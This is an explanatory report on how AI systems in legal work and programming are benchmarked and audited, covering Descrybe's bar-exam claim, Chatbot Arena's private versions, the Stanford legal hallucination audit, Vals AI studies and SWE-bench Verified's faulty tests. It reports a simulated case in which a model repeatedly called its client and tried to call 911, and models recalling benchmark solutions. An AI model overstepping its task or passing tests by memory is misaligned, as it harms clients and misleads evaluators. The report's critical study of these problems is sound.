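Descrybe, which sells legal research tools, tested its own product, DescrybeLM, on a practice version of the multistate bar exam, a multiple-choice test for aspiring US lawyers. In March 2026, it announced that DescrybeLM had answered all 200 questions correctly (Descrybe, 2026). ChatGPT 5.2 got 187 right, Gemini 3 Pro 184 and Claude Opus 4.5 177.

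Luck is not a plausible explanation for the difference in scores. DescrybeLM correctly answered every question that ChatGPT did, plus 13 that ChatGPT missed. If the two were equally good, each would have had an even chance of coming out ahead on each of those 13 questions, and the chance of DescrybeLM doing so on all 13 would be one in 8,192.

Factors other than better legal reasoning could explain the results. The practice exam is on sale, so any of the four systems may have been trained on its questions. LawNext's *AI Legal Research Startup Descrybe Launches Legal Reasoning Tool* (2026) reports that Descrybe acknowledged this. The company had also trained DescrybeLM on another product from the same examiners. Even if none of the questions overlapped, that training could have taught DescrybeLM how these examiners write questions and which legal rules they prefer to test.

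The test also compares a product with models that lack its additions. Descrybe says its research system combines foundation models, which are general-purpose models developed by other companies, with its own legal database and search tools. None of the systems could search the open web during the test, so a lawyer who uses ChatGPT with web search might get better or worse results than the score of 187 suggests. To show how much its additions contribute, Descrybe would have to test the same foundation model with and without them.

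Descrybe, which built DescrybeLM, ran the test with one attempt per question, so the results don't measure consistency. GPT-5.2 scored the answers, although it belongs to the same family as one of the tested models. As precautions, a human expert wrote the rubric before scoring began, Descrybe hid the systems' names from the grader, and the company published its scoring log for all 800 answers.

#### Another reading of Descrybe's data

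Because Descrybe published its counts, readers can check its conclusions, including its claim that comparing answers from several general-purpose models is not a reliable safeguard. There were 40 questions that at least one of the three models missed, 11 that at least two missed, and only one that all three missed.

Those numbers are fairly good evidence that comparing answers helps. All three models were right, and therefore agreed, on 160 questions. They disagreed on the 39 questions that at least one got right and at least one got wrong. A lawyer who researched only those 39 would have caught every error except, at most, those on the one question all three missed. As Descrybe points out, disagreement shows the lawyer which questions to check, but not which model is right. Models may get the same questions wrong more often in other kinds of work, as Kelly and colleagues found with some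 easy questions.

Descrybe also emphasises that 49 of the 52 wrong answers were "confidently wrong", meaning that they gave no sign of doubt. However, the grader used a separate flag for overconfidence and applied it to only one of the 52. A buyer would also need to know how many of the correct answers gave no sign of doubt. If nearly all of them gave none, these models write confidently whether they are right or wrong, and a lawyer can't use their tone to judge whether an answer is correct.

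Descrybe now cites the perfect score on its website, without the caveats, to promote Legal Engine, which adds the company's research tools to ChatGPT, Claude and other assistants. But the company tested DescrybeLM, and a different assistant using some of the same tools might do better or worse.

### Blinded doctors and a vendor's criteria

John Snow Labs, which develops language models for healthcare, had doctors compare two of its models with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now well out of date. *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, 2025) describes the method. Doctors wrote 500 new cases to avoid questions that the models might have seen in training. The evaluators saw the answers in random order, without the models' names, and could prefer one, call them equal or reject them all.

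On summaries of clinical text, the doctors preferred the company's smaller model for clinical relevance in 48% of comparisons and GPT-4o in 25%. The paper's summary describes the model as preferred "45% to 92% more often", and the upper figure is there because 48 is 92% more than 25. A buyer could mistake the 92% for the model's win rate, which was 48%.

Blinding stops graders from favouring a model because of who made it, but the vendor still influences the criteria. The doctors judged factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness, which were weighted equally. Kocaman acknowledges that the company's models may have done well on conciseness because their training focused on brevity. A hospital that cares mainly about accuracy should look at the factuality results separately.

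Those results are hard to interpret because the doctors agreed so little. In the comparison of the smaller model with GPT-4o, the intraclass correlation for a single doctor's judgment of factuality ranged from −0.10 to 0.14, depending on the version of the statistic, and for the average of three doctors it was at most 0.33, which is still poor. The overall preference could still be right, because random errors tend to shrink a real lead. But if doctors can't agree on which of two answers is more accurate, their votes are weak evidence about accuracy.

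The doctors' independence is also unclear. Kocaman describes them in one passage as employees and in another as external contractors who had worked with the company before. Kocaman declares no conflicts of interest, although the company that developed the winning model ran the study. The paper does suggest that future studies use fully independent audit teams. The company also published its test cases and acknowledged that its smaller model did not beat GPT-4o for clinical relevance on open-ended medical questions.

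### When only the best result appears

A vendor can run every test honestly and still mislead buyers by publishing only the best result. Suppose the contract assistant finds 90% of change-of-control clauses overall. On a test with 100 clauses, it has about a 6% chance of finding 95 or more. If the vendor runs ten such tests, each with different clauses, the assistant has about a 45% chance of scoring 95% or better on at least one.

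#### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into ratings and has reported more than 3 million votes on over 400 models.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large developers could test many unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025. To see how much this could help, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The margins of error overlapped in both pairs, so luck may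 also explain part of the gap between the two different versions.

The margins suggest how large the effect of luck could be. A margin of about 21 points either way corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11. The highest of 27 normally distributed results is typically about two standard deviations above the average, so the best of 27 identical copies would get a rating about 22 points too high. Real differences between versions would add to the gain. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect but give conflicting figures, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

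LMArena replied that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. According to The Decoder, LMArena also disputed the claim that submitting several versions automatically gives a developer an advantage. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this reply ignored the main problem, that the other scores remain unpublished.

Developers normally test several versions of a model and release the best, and users benefit if it really is better. But the version that scores highest in private testing was probably also lucky, and its rating will be too high if it includes votes from that testing. The Arena could remove this error by discarding those votes and collecting new ones after release.

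Singh and colleagues disclosed an interest of their own, since several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena. They began the study after noticing that users saw one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* explains that the company shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience.

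The study also shows that testers who depend on a vendor for access can give it data that raises its model's scores. A developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every request that Arena users send to the model. When Singh and colleagues trained a model with 70% Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. A developer could also train on private test questions, because a tester has to send them to the developer's servers to get answers. A law firm should therefore check that its contract with the vendor forbids training on anything the firm submits.

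#### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A vendor that funds a test may also get to see the questions. Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark for its o3 model. OpenAI had access to many of the problems and their solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know this.

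Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied to critics that the organisation should have been more open, but that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was keeping a separate set hidden from OpenAI to check the results. Outsiders cannot verify a verbal promise, but they can compare a model's scores on the two sets. If the model does much better on the problems its developer has seen than on equally hard hidden ones, the developer has probably benefited from its access. Readers should have known about the funding when the score came out, whether or not OpenAI cheated.

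### The case for vendor tests

Vendors often have better test material than anyone else. Pearl uses questions from real customers, while academic researchers often have to invent theirs. Legal publishers employ lawyers who know what a usable memo looks like. Thomson Reuters (2026) says its attorneys judge new AI features on real legal tasks, and that it considers a feature ready only when the feature improves on their standard. Buyers benefit from such tests even if the company never publishes a score.

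A commercial tester can also publish enough for critics to find its mistakes. Akyürek and colleagues released PRBench's tasks and all 19,356 of its grading criteria, so a lawyer can challenge any criterion that seems wrong. Algolia, a search company that ranks AI models on its own leaderboard, offers the models' developers full test transcripts on request, and developers with low scores have good reason to check them for errors.

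Independent tests sometimes produce results close to vendors' published figures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Epoch AI got results within three percentage points of the developers' own for models including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.

Testing firms can create conditions that public benchmarks usually lack. Signal65 runs every job twice, once with the disorganised data that companies tend to accumulate and once with organised data. A law firm with 20 years of badly named files would learn more from the score on disorganised data than from an average of the two.

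Some organisations that test models don't sell AI. *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub*, from EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, covers multiple-choice questions, short answers and repeated runs. It found that models are less accurate on more complex, expert-level questions and generally do worse when they write an answer than when they choose one. Law firms could set up something similar through a professional association and share the cost of tasks that no vendor has chosen.

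Independent audits can still be wrong, however, and vendors can help correct them. Princeton University's *CORE-Bench Hard* tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored much lower with the university's own agent software than it later did with Anthropic's Claude Code. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, submitted the new setup. The organisers also corrected several grading errors, then declared the benchmark solved.

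### What an independent audit requires

#### Access

An auditor needs to test the product that customers use, with the same model, settings and document search. Singh and colleagues warn that the version of a model on a public leaderboard may differ from the one developers sell. If the terms of service allow it, the safest approach is to buy an ordinary account without telling the vendor who it is for. For an agent, the auditor also needs a record of each step to catch unsafe actions.

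Auditors also need access for long enough to do repeated runs, and the vendor must not be able to end it when early results look bad. An audit contract should specify the number of runs, the period of access and what happens if the vendor updates the product before testing ends.

#### Criteria

The auditor should define success and failure before seeing any answers. For contract review, the criteria would also state which errors are severe and what rate of each is acceptable. If the auditor sets the limits afterwards, it can fit them to the result.

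The criteria should also reflect what the buyer needs. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single ranking can misrepresent users who want very different things from a model. A litigation team may want every possible argument, while a company's legal department may want two paragraphs it can act on. An auditor should report results for each such group separately.

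#### The right to publish

The auditor must be able to publish whatever it finds. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena permanently publish every result, including those for private versions, and limit how many versions a developer can test at once, suggesting a maximum of three. In an audit, registering each test before it starts would serve the same purpose as publishing every result, because readers could see if a test never produced a report.

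The vendor should still see the findings before publication and point out mistakes, as Anthropic's researcher did with CORE-Bench. The auditor can print the vendor's objections next to the results, but the vendor should not be able to delay the report indefinitely.

#### Auditing a company and testing a product

From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The law, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require such audits. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

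An audit of this kind examines how a developer manages serious risks and whether it meets its legal obligations, while a test of a contract assistant examines one product's work for one kind of customer. A developer could pass its annual audit while an assistant built on its model overlooks one change-of-control clause in ten. The assistant's seller may also be a different company, too small for the law to cover.

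ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. A certified vendor has shown an outside assessor that it has suitable policies and follows them. This gives a buyer some assurance that the vendor will investigate complaints and control changes to its product, but the certificate does not include an error rate for the buyer's contracts.

Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a compliance company, told Newsweek that buyers should ask whether they can produce evidence that a system performed correctly on their own work. He also wants reviewers to be able to reconstruct a decision later. For the contract assistant, that means keeping the version number, the files it received, the passages it retrieved and the answer it gave. If a client complains about a missed clause, the firm can find out whether the scanning, the search or the model caused the error.

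### What a test report should disclose

A buyer can weigh a test from any of the four arrangements if the report includes:

- **Control and money:** who chose the tasks, who paid, who could have stopped publication, and what each of them sells.
- **The tested system:** the product, model version, settings and date, and whether ordinary customers get the same configuration.
- **Unpublished tests:** how many versions and sets of tasks the tester tried, with all the results.
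- **The tasks:** where they came from, some examples, and whether any developer could have seen them or trained on similar ones.
- **The grading:** who wrote the reference answers, who or what scored the responses, whether the graders knew which system they were judging, and how often they agreed.
- **The calculation:** the formula behind the headline figure, the number of answers at each score, and a separate count of severe errors.
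- **Uncertainty:** the number of tasks, the number of runs per task and the margin of error.
- **Comparisons:** how qualified people did on the same tasks and, if the vendor credits its own additions, how the underlying model did without them.
- **Records:** the answers and scoring log, or a way for an outside reviewer to inspect them if they are confidential.

By these criteria, Descrybe's report is easier to assess than Pearl's press release, even though Descrybe tested its own product and Pearl tested other companies' models. If a vendor leaves out an item, the buyer can ask for it and, if the vendor refuses, recalculate the result on a less favourable assumption. For example, if a vendor claims 95% on 100 clauses but won't disclose how many tests it ran, its assistant could still miss one clause in ten.

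## Audits of AI in legal work

Stanford University researchers and the testing company Vals AI have each tested AI products that lawyers use, and a public database lists court cases in which AI errors reached a judge. These three sources count different kinds of errors.

### Errors that a quick check catches or misses

Suppose the firm asks a research tool whether, under a certain state's law, selling a company's shares counts as assigning its contracts. The tool might cite a case that doesn't exist. A lawyer can discover this in a minute by looking up the citation.

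If an answer cites a real case that doesn't support it, only a lawyer who reads the decision, rather than just looking up the citation, will notice the error. The Stanford audit, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), describes an answer from Westlaw's research tool that cited a Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the court had held.

An AI tool's answer might also rely on overruled law. A citator, which shows how later courts have treated a case, flags an overruled case only if the answer cites it. One answer from LexisNexis's tool applied an abortion law standard that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2022, but cited a different case that merely described the standard. That case was still good law, so the citator showed a positive symbol. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case.

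Readers can often spot a case from the wrong jurisdiction by the name of the court, but it is harder to notice that a court has overruled its own earlier decision. One Westlaw answer gave a federal appeals panel's ruling that the full court had later overruled.

Omissions are the hardest errors to catch because the reviewer has no claim or citation to look up. If a model's answer covers share sales but leaves out an exception that applies to the client, only a lawyer who knows the subject or repeats the research will find the omission.

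### The Stanford audit

Magesh and colleagues tested three products in spring 2024: LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two from Thomson Reuters, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. All three used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database and passes the results to a language model, which writes the answer. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive had said the method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

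The researchers asked each product the same 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on changes in the law, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers took 40 of the questions word for word from LegalBench and a bar exam course and wrote or adapted the rest.

The researchers registered the questions on March 22, 2024, before testing began, so they could not later drop questions that the products answered well or add ones that the products answered badly. There were two small exceptions. They had already tried one of the questions, and they reworded some during testing and marked these changes in their data.

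#### Separate scores for correctness and sources

The researchers first classified each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal. If it was correct, they checked whether its sources supported it. In their example, the question is whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. A "yes" that cites *Obergefell v. Hodges* is correct and supported, while one that cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is correct but unsupported.

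They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect or cited a source that did not support it. They counted it as incomplete if the product refused to answer or gave no source for its key claims. A fourth evaluator, who hadn't seen the first verdicts, graded 48 of the answers again and agreed with those verdicts 85.4% of the time (Cohen's kappa of 0.77). That is much higher agreement than GDPval's experts reached when choosing the better of two pieces of work.

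| Product, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows how much refusals can make a product look better. Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI, but only because it often gave no complete answer. It searched only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, which didn't cover many of the questions.

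Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more room for mistakes. If every word were equally likely to contain an error, Lexis+ AI's error rate would rise from 17% to about 26% if its answers were as long as Westlaw's. Length could therefore explain roughly half of the gap between the two products' error rates.

The products also failed for different reasons. Magesh and colleagues compared each hallucinated answer with the documents the product had found. Poor search contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's errors and 20% of Westlaw's. Westlaw's tool more often found useful documents but misread them, and faulty reasoning contributed to 61% of its errors. At the time, a lawyer using Lexis+ AI had most reason to check whether it had missed a better case, while a Westlaw user had most reason to read the cases it cited.

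#### The vendors' replies and the age of the results

LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test and said it promised only that all linked citations were free of hallucinations, "not perfection". That can be true if it means only that every link leads to a real document. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, it offered a real case that another judge had decided.

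Thomson Reuters refused three requests from researchers for access to Westlaw's tool. It granted access after they published their first results, which covered Ask Practical Law AI but not the Westlaw tool.

These rates are out of date. The *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published the paper in 2025, which makes the figures look newer than they are, and *Handling Hallucinations*, a June 2026 post from UNC Law Library, still gives 17% to 33% as the rate at which such systems hallucinate. Even in 2024, the figures did not describe everyday use, because the researchers chose difficult questions to test whether search had solved the problem. The results refuted the vendors' broader claims, and other auditors can reuse the method on any new product.

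The method's one important gap is that it did not count an omitted issue as an error. The researchers marked an answer correct if everything in it was true, even if it dealt with only part of the question.

### Seven tasks, four vendors and a group of lawyers

Vals AI's studies penalise omissions. For the first study, in February 2025, it asked eight law firms for sample tasks, model answers and the points a good answer must include. An AI grader decided whether each answer contained each point, and for most tasks the score was the share of points that passed. People then reviewed the failed points, which would correct marks that were too harsh but not those that were too generous.

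The products tested were CoCounsel from Thomson Reuters, Vincent AI from vLex, Harvey Assistant and Vecflow's Oliver. For comparison, a legal services company recruited "average" independent lawyers, who had two weeks and believed they were working for an ordinary client. Some documents ran to 900 pages.

| Task | Products tested | Lawyers | Best product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting text from documents | 4 | 71.1% | Harvey, 75.1% |
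| Answering questions about a document | 4 | 70.1% | Harvey, 94.8% |
| Summarising documents | 4 | 50.3% | CoCounsel, 77.2% |
| Amending contracts and reviewing changes | 2 | 79.7% | Harvey, 59.4% |
| Analysing court transcripts | 2 | 53.7% | Harvey, 77.8% |
| Compiling chronologies | 3 | 80.2% | Harvey, 80.2% |
| Researching company filings | 1 | 70.1% | Oliver, 55.2% |

Vals AI also gives Harvey's score for contract amendments as 65.0%, but 59.4% is probably right. The task has 69 points, and 41 of them is 59.4%, while no whole number of points gives 65.0%.

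Some of the AI tools' leads over the lawyers are too small to mean much. Vals AI reports a margin of 5.2 points for the lawyers' score of 70.1%, but this is one standard error, and a 95% margin would be about twice as wide. Harvey's 94.8% is clearly higher than the lawyers' score. Vals AI also describes Vincent AI's 72.7% as surpassing the lawyers, but that 2.6-point lead could easily be luck.

The lawyers lost many points because they wrote short answers. When asked whether a party could terminate a contract for breach, they correctly said yes but left out that the other party sometimes had time to fix the breach. All the products included this. The omission deserved a penalty because a client who terminated without giving that time could end up in breach itself. However, a lawyer with a real client might have asked what the answer was for and added the detail.

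The extraction task is the closest to the firm's search for change-of-control clauses. Every product could copy out a section headed "Assignment". When a contract had three separate disclaimers of warranties, every product found at least one, but none found all three. Another contract promised a customer treatment as good as any other customer's, without calling this a "most favoured nation" clause. The lawyers and CoCounsel found the clause, but the other three products missed it. The patterned assistant similarly overlooks change-of-control clauses that don't use that term.

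### Two hundred research questions

Vals AI covered legal research in a separate study, the *Vals Legal AI Report* (*VLAIR*), which it published in October 2025. It gave three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT 200 questions each that law firms had written about US law. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had produced it.

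The graders gave up to three points for accuracy (A), up to three for the authority of the sources (S) and up to two for presentation (P). The overall score was

50 × A/3 + 40 × S/3 + 10 × P/2.

The four products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. But under this formula, an answer that cites the right case and states its holding backwards could still get 50%, with zero for accuracy and full marks for the rest. The accuracy scores are therefore more useful to a firm. According to LawNext, they were 79% to 81% for the products and 71% for the lawyers. ChatGPT was as accurate as the legal products but scored 70% for its sources, below their average of 76%.

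Graders gave partial marks, so an accuracy score of 80% does not mean that 80% of the answers were right. The products had the better average, but Vals AI reports that the lawyers received fewer zeros, the mark for a wrong or missing answer. A firm that worries most about wholly wrong answers might prefer the lawyers' results.

Two questions show how each side lost marks. The first was whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organisations. The lawyers gave the general rule but did not properly explain the exceptions, and scored 18%, while the products scored 80% to 100%. The second was about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed broker in California. The lawyers recognised it as a securities question and scored 100%. The products scored between 3% and 80% because they treated it as a real estate question or found the wrong part of the law.

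Vals AI reports that the products beat the lawyers on 75% of questions, by an average of 31 points, and that when the lawyers won, they led by an average of nine. These figures should be treated with caution because they imply an overall lead of about 21 points for the products, but the published totals show a lead of only five to nine.

#### How the lawyers worked

A US law firm supplied lawyers experienced in legal research. They had two weeks, could use any tool except generative AI, and could not ask follow-up questions. They averaged about 23 minutes per question. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) points out that they seem to have had no strong incentive to keep researching and no supervising partner to send weak work back. Their score of 69% therefore reflects work closer to an unreviewed first draft than to what a firm would send to a client.

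The questions were also easier in one respect than those lawyers face, because most included instructions on which law to search, such as "Search California primary law". The study therefore provided little evidence about whether a product would choose the wrong jurisdiction on its own. Scores were 14 points lower on average on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's score did not fall.

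### The vendors that withdrew or stayed out

Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before it publishes. LexisNexis withdrew from the February study after Vals AI had written the report, Harvey withdrew from company filings research, and vLex withdrew from chronologies. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part in the October study, and vLex agreed to but then withdrew, saying the test was not designed for enterprise AI tools.

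Letting vendors withdraw can raise the published average even if every published score is correct. Suppose six products score 82%, 80%, 78%, 72%, 68% and 64%, an average of 74%. If the bottom three withdraw, the published average rises to 80%. Outsiders can't tell whether low scores caused any of the real withdrawals. Artificial Lawyer suggests that a large vendor has more to lose from coming second by even one point, and reports that some vendors complain that results are out of date by the time they appear.

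The absences matter most for the comparison between ChatGPT and specialist products. ChatGPT came close to three small companies' products in the October study, but the study did not compare it with the research tools that most US lawyers use. The study also does not update the Stanford figures for Lexis+ AI and Westlaw. Thomson Reuters still promotes CoCounsel with the February results in *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work*. Vals AI discloses that at least one participant in each study was also its customer.

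Vals AI planned to repeat its study every year, but it seems not to have run a 2026 round for lawyers' products. The closest equivalent is a test of 23 AI models as a first source of help for members of the public with civil legal problems. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reports that the models met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing people to local services.

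### Invented citations in court

The October study did not cover research for court filings. Its project lead told Artificial Lawyer that this is where the big problems with public chatbots have appeared. Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material made up by AI. It excludes mere allegations, with a few exceptions.

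The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, from 2023, in which two New York lawyers cited at least six cases that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Charlotin had found 206 cases by July 2025, according to MPR News (2025). By October 10, 2026, the database listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to a blog post by Vaquill AI. These figures count cases, so they are a poor measure of the number of errors. Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* (2026) describes one lawyer whose filings contained at least 46 hallucinations.

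Invented cases are the most common type of error in the database, according to Social Science Space's analysis of incidents up to December 2025. They are also the easiest for a judge or an opposing lawyer to prove. When a lawyer misdescribes a real case, the error is more likely to go unnoticed, so the database probably understates how common such errors are relative to invented cases.

#### Why the count is not a failure rate

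Calculating a failure rate requires dividing the number of failures by the number of times people used AI for court filings, and nobody has counted those uses. Suppose lawyers file a million documents written with AI in one year, and courts find invented citations in 500 of them. The next year, lawyers file four million, and courts find invented citations in 1,000. The failure rate has halved, from one in 2,000 to one in 4,000, even though the number of failures has doubled.

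*Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms* (Blake, 2026) reports that the share of firms with 20 or more lawyers that had fully adopted generative AI rose from 11% to 28% in a year. This figure can't serve as the missing number because it counts firms instead of filings, and many people in the database had no lawyer.

Even the number of filings would not be enough to work out how often AI invents a case. The number of recorded cases is roughly

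filings written with AI × share with an invented citation × share that the user fails to catch × share that a court catches and Charlotin records.

The number of cases in Charlotin's database can change even when the AI does not. It grows if judges begin checking every citation and falls if lawyers check more carefully. Charlotin told the broadcaster NPR in July 2025 that he suspected there were many more cases than he had found. The database is good evidence that people file AI output without checking it and that courts punish them for it, but a firm can't use it to choose between two products.

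### Accuracy, repeat runs and severity

The Stanford audit showed that search does not eliminate false or poorly supported answers, and the October study found that some products could beat unsupervised lawyers on average. Neither gives an error rate for a product on sale today, since Vals AI collected its answers in July 2025. More recent results, such as those from LegalBench and Descrybe's bar exam, come from narrower questions that mostly have one right answer.

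None of these audits published a measure of consistency. Magesh and colleagues scored one answer per question and noted that the same question might get a different answer the next time. For the October study, Vals AI sent each question to each product at least three times but did not report how often the answers agreed. If Vals AI kept all the answers, it could still have them graded and publish a consistency score for each product.

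The audits also provide little information about the severity of errors. In the Stanford audit, naming the wrong author of an opinion counted the same as stating the opposite of what the Supreme Court had decided. Vals AI's graders took marks off for serious mistakes, but they based the marks on how wrong an answer was, not how much it could harm a client. PRBench comes closer to measuring severity because it deducts points for harmful advice.

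Litil Labs' *Malpractice Bench* (2026) reports separately how often each model served its client properly and how often it committed malpractice. The company had 11 models act as lawyers in 641 simulated cases, each with up to 200 turns of emails, phone calls and court filings. An accuracy score for the legal work alone would omit some of the models' behavior. For example, one model hired to review four pages called its client 173 times and tried to call 911, the US emergency number, 85 times.

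Litil Labs offers its own AI models and services, and its test used simulated clients, so the results need the same scrutiny as any vendor's test. The sample is also small for detecting rare harms. If the company divided the cases evenly, each model handled about 58. A model that committed no malpractice in those cases could still commit it in about 5% of similar ones.

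## Audits of AI in programming

Code looks much easier to evaluate than legal research because a computer can run it. A programmer writes tests that give the program some input and check the result, and the computer can repeat them after every change. Most coding benchmarks therefore count a task as done when the tests pass, but the people who maintain a software project usually want more than that before they accept a change.

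### What tests leave out

Suppose the law firm's programmers maintain a tool that calculates notice deadlines, and an AI agent adds support for notice periods in months. All the tests pass, but perhaps none covers a period that starts on January 31, so nobody knows what date the tool will give. The new code might let a malicious contract file overwrite other files on the firm's server. It might also duplicate an existing date function, or be so tangled that the next programmer needs a day to change it.

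Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, give a real example of code that behaves correctly but fails review. Their employer, Cognition, sells a coding agent, and open-source developers wrote the benchmark's tasks for projects they maintain. One task is to create a single function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that handles every warning in a program. It must add the word "warning" and send the message to the error stream, the channel programs use to report problems. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error stream.

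The user sees the same text either way, so testing the output cannot distinguish the two versions. But if the maintainers later make the function write warnings to a file, the first line will go to the file and the rest will still go to the screen. Under the task's criteria, this is grounds for rejecting the change.

### How SWE-bench Verified scores a patch

SWE-bench Verified, long the standard coding benchmark, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts with an issue, a bug report or request posted on the code-hosting site GitHub. The model receives the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and produces a patch, a set of changes to the code.

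Two sets of tests then decide the result, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once a patch fixes the issue. Tests in the second set pass before and after a correct fix, so a failure there means the patch broke something else. The model doesn't see either set, and its patch must pass every test in both.

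In one issue, Django, a framework for building websites, searched its database for a user even when nobody had supplied a username. One test could check that the fix stops this search, and others could check that ordinary logins still work. The score does not measure whether a Django developer would want the patch.

### OpenAI's audit of the benchmark

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, with three engineers per task, and keeping the 500 that seemed sound. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to stop too.

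It had audited 138 of the 500 tasks, choosing those that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4%, or about 82 tasks:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded details that a correct fix did not need. One task's tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a working fix with any other function name failed.
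- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the issue never mentioned. One patch in the original project had fixed three problems. The task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because a strong model often failed them. The audit started from failures, as did the τ-bench review, which began with tasks nearly every agent failed, so it could easily have missed tests that accept bad patches. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", mentions an earlier estimate that 5–10% of tasks have errors. The 82 flawed tasks OpenAI found already make up 16.4% of the benchmark.

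OpenAI also looked for signs that models had seen the solutions by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task over up to 15 turns. Given a fragment of the Django issue, GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix, including its exact condition. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word from another task's code, and Gemini 3 Flash recited a task's description and solution from its ID alone. GPT-5 could see the solutions while asking questions, so it could have leaked hints, but OpenAI had a second model check the strongest cases for this.

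Memory can also help a model pass a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the issue did not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django.

### What current scores can still show

In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* results, last updated on September 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5 leads with 97.0%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro with 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 96.2%. Seven models score 95% or more. Vals AI no longer tests new models on the benchmark because there is so little room left to improve.

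These scores are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit unless the models can supply details missing from the issues. If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks in total, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. It may have memorized the original solutions or be good at predicting what a project's developers would have named a function, but the score does not show which.

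Anthropic has argued that memorization does not explain its own models' gains. According to *SWE-bench*, a page of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company had a Claude model estimate the probability that each patch came from memory, looking for copied code and distinctive comments. This check should catch a patch reproduced from memory, but it could more easily miss one where the model remembered a single parameter name and wrote the rest itself.

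A high score is still evidence that a model can navigate a large project and make a small repair. It is little evidence of how the model would handle larger jobs, because human programmers would need less than an hour for 455 of the 500 tasks. A buyer can also use the benchmark, like LegalBench, to rule out weak models, such as the lowest scorer, at 7.8%. But the two-point gap between Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 represents ten tasks, fewer than the benchmark's faulty tasks. The leaders differ more clearly in price, with Opus 5 costing $1.29 per task and DeepSeek's model $0.10.

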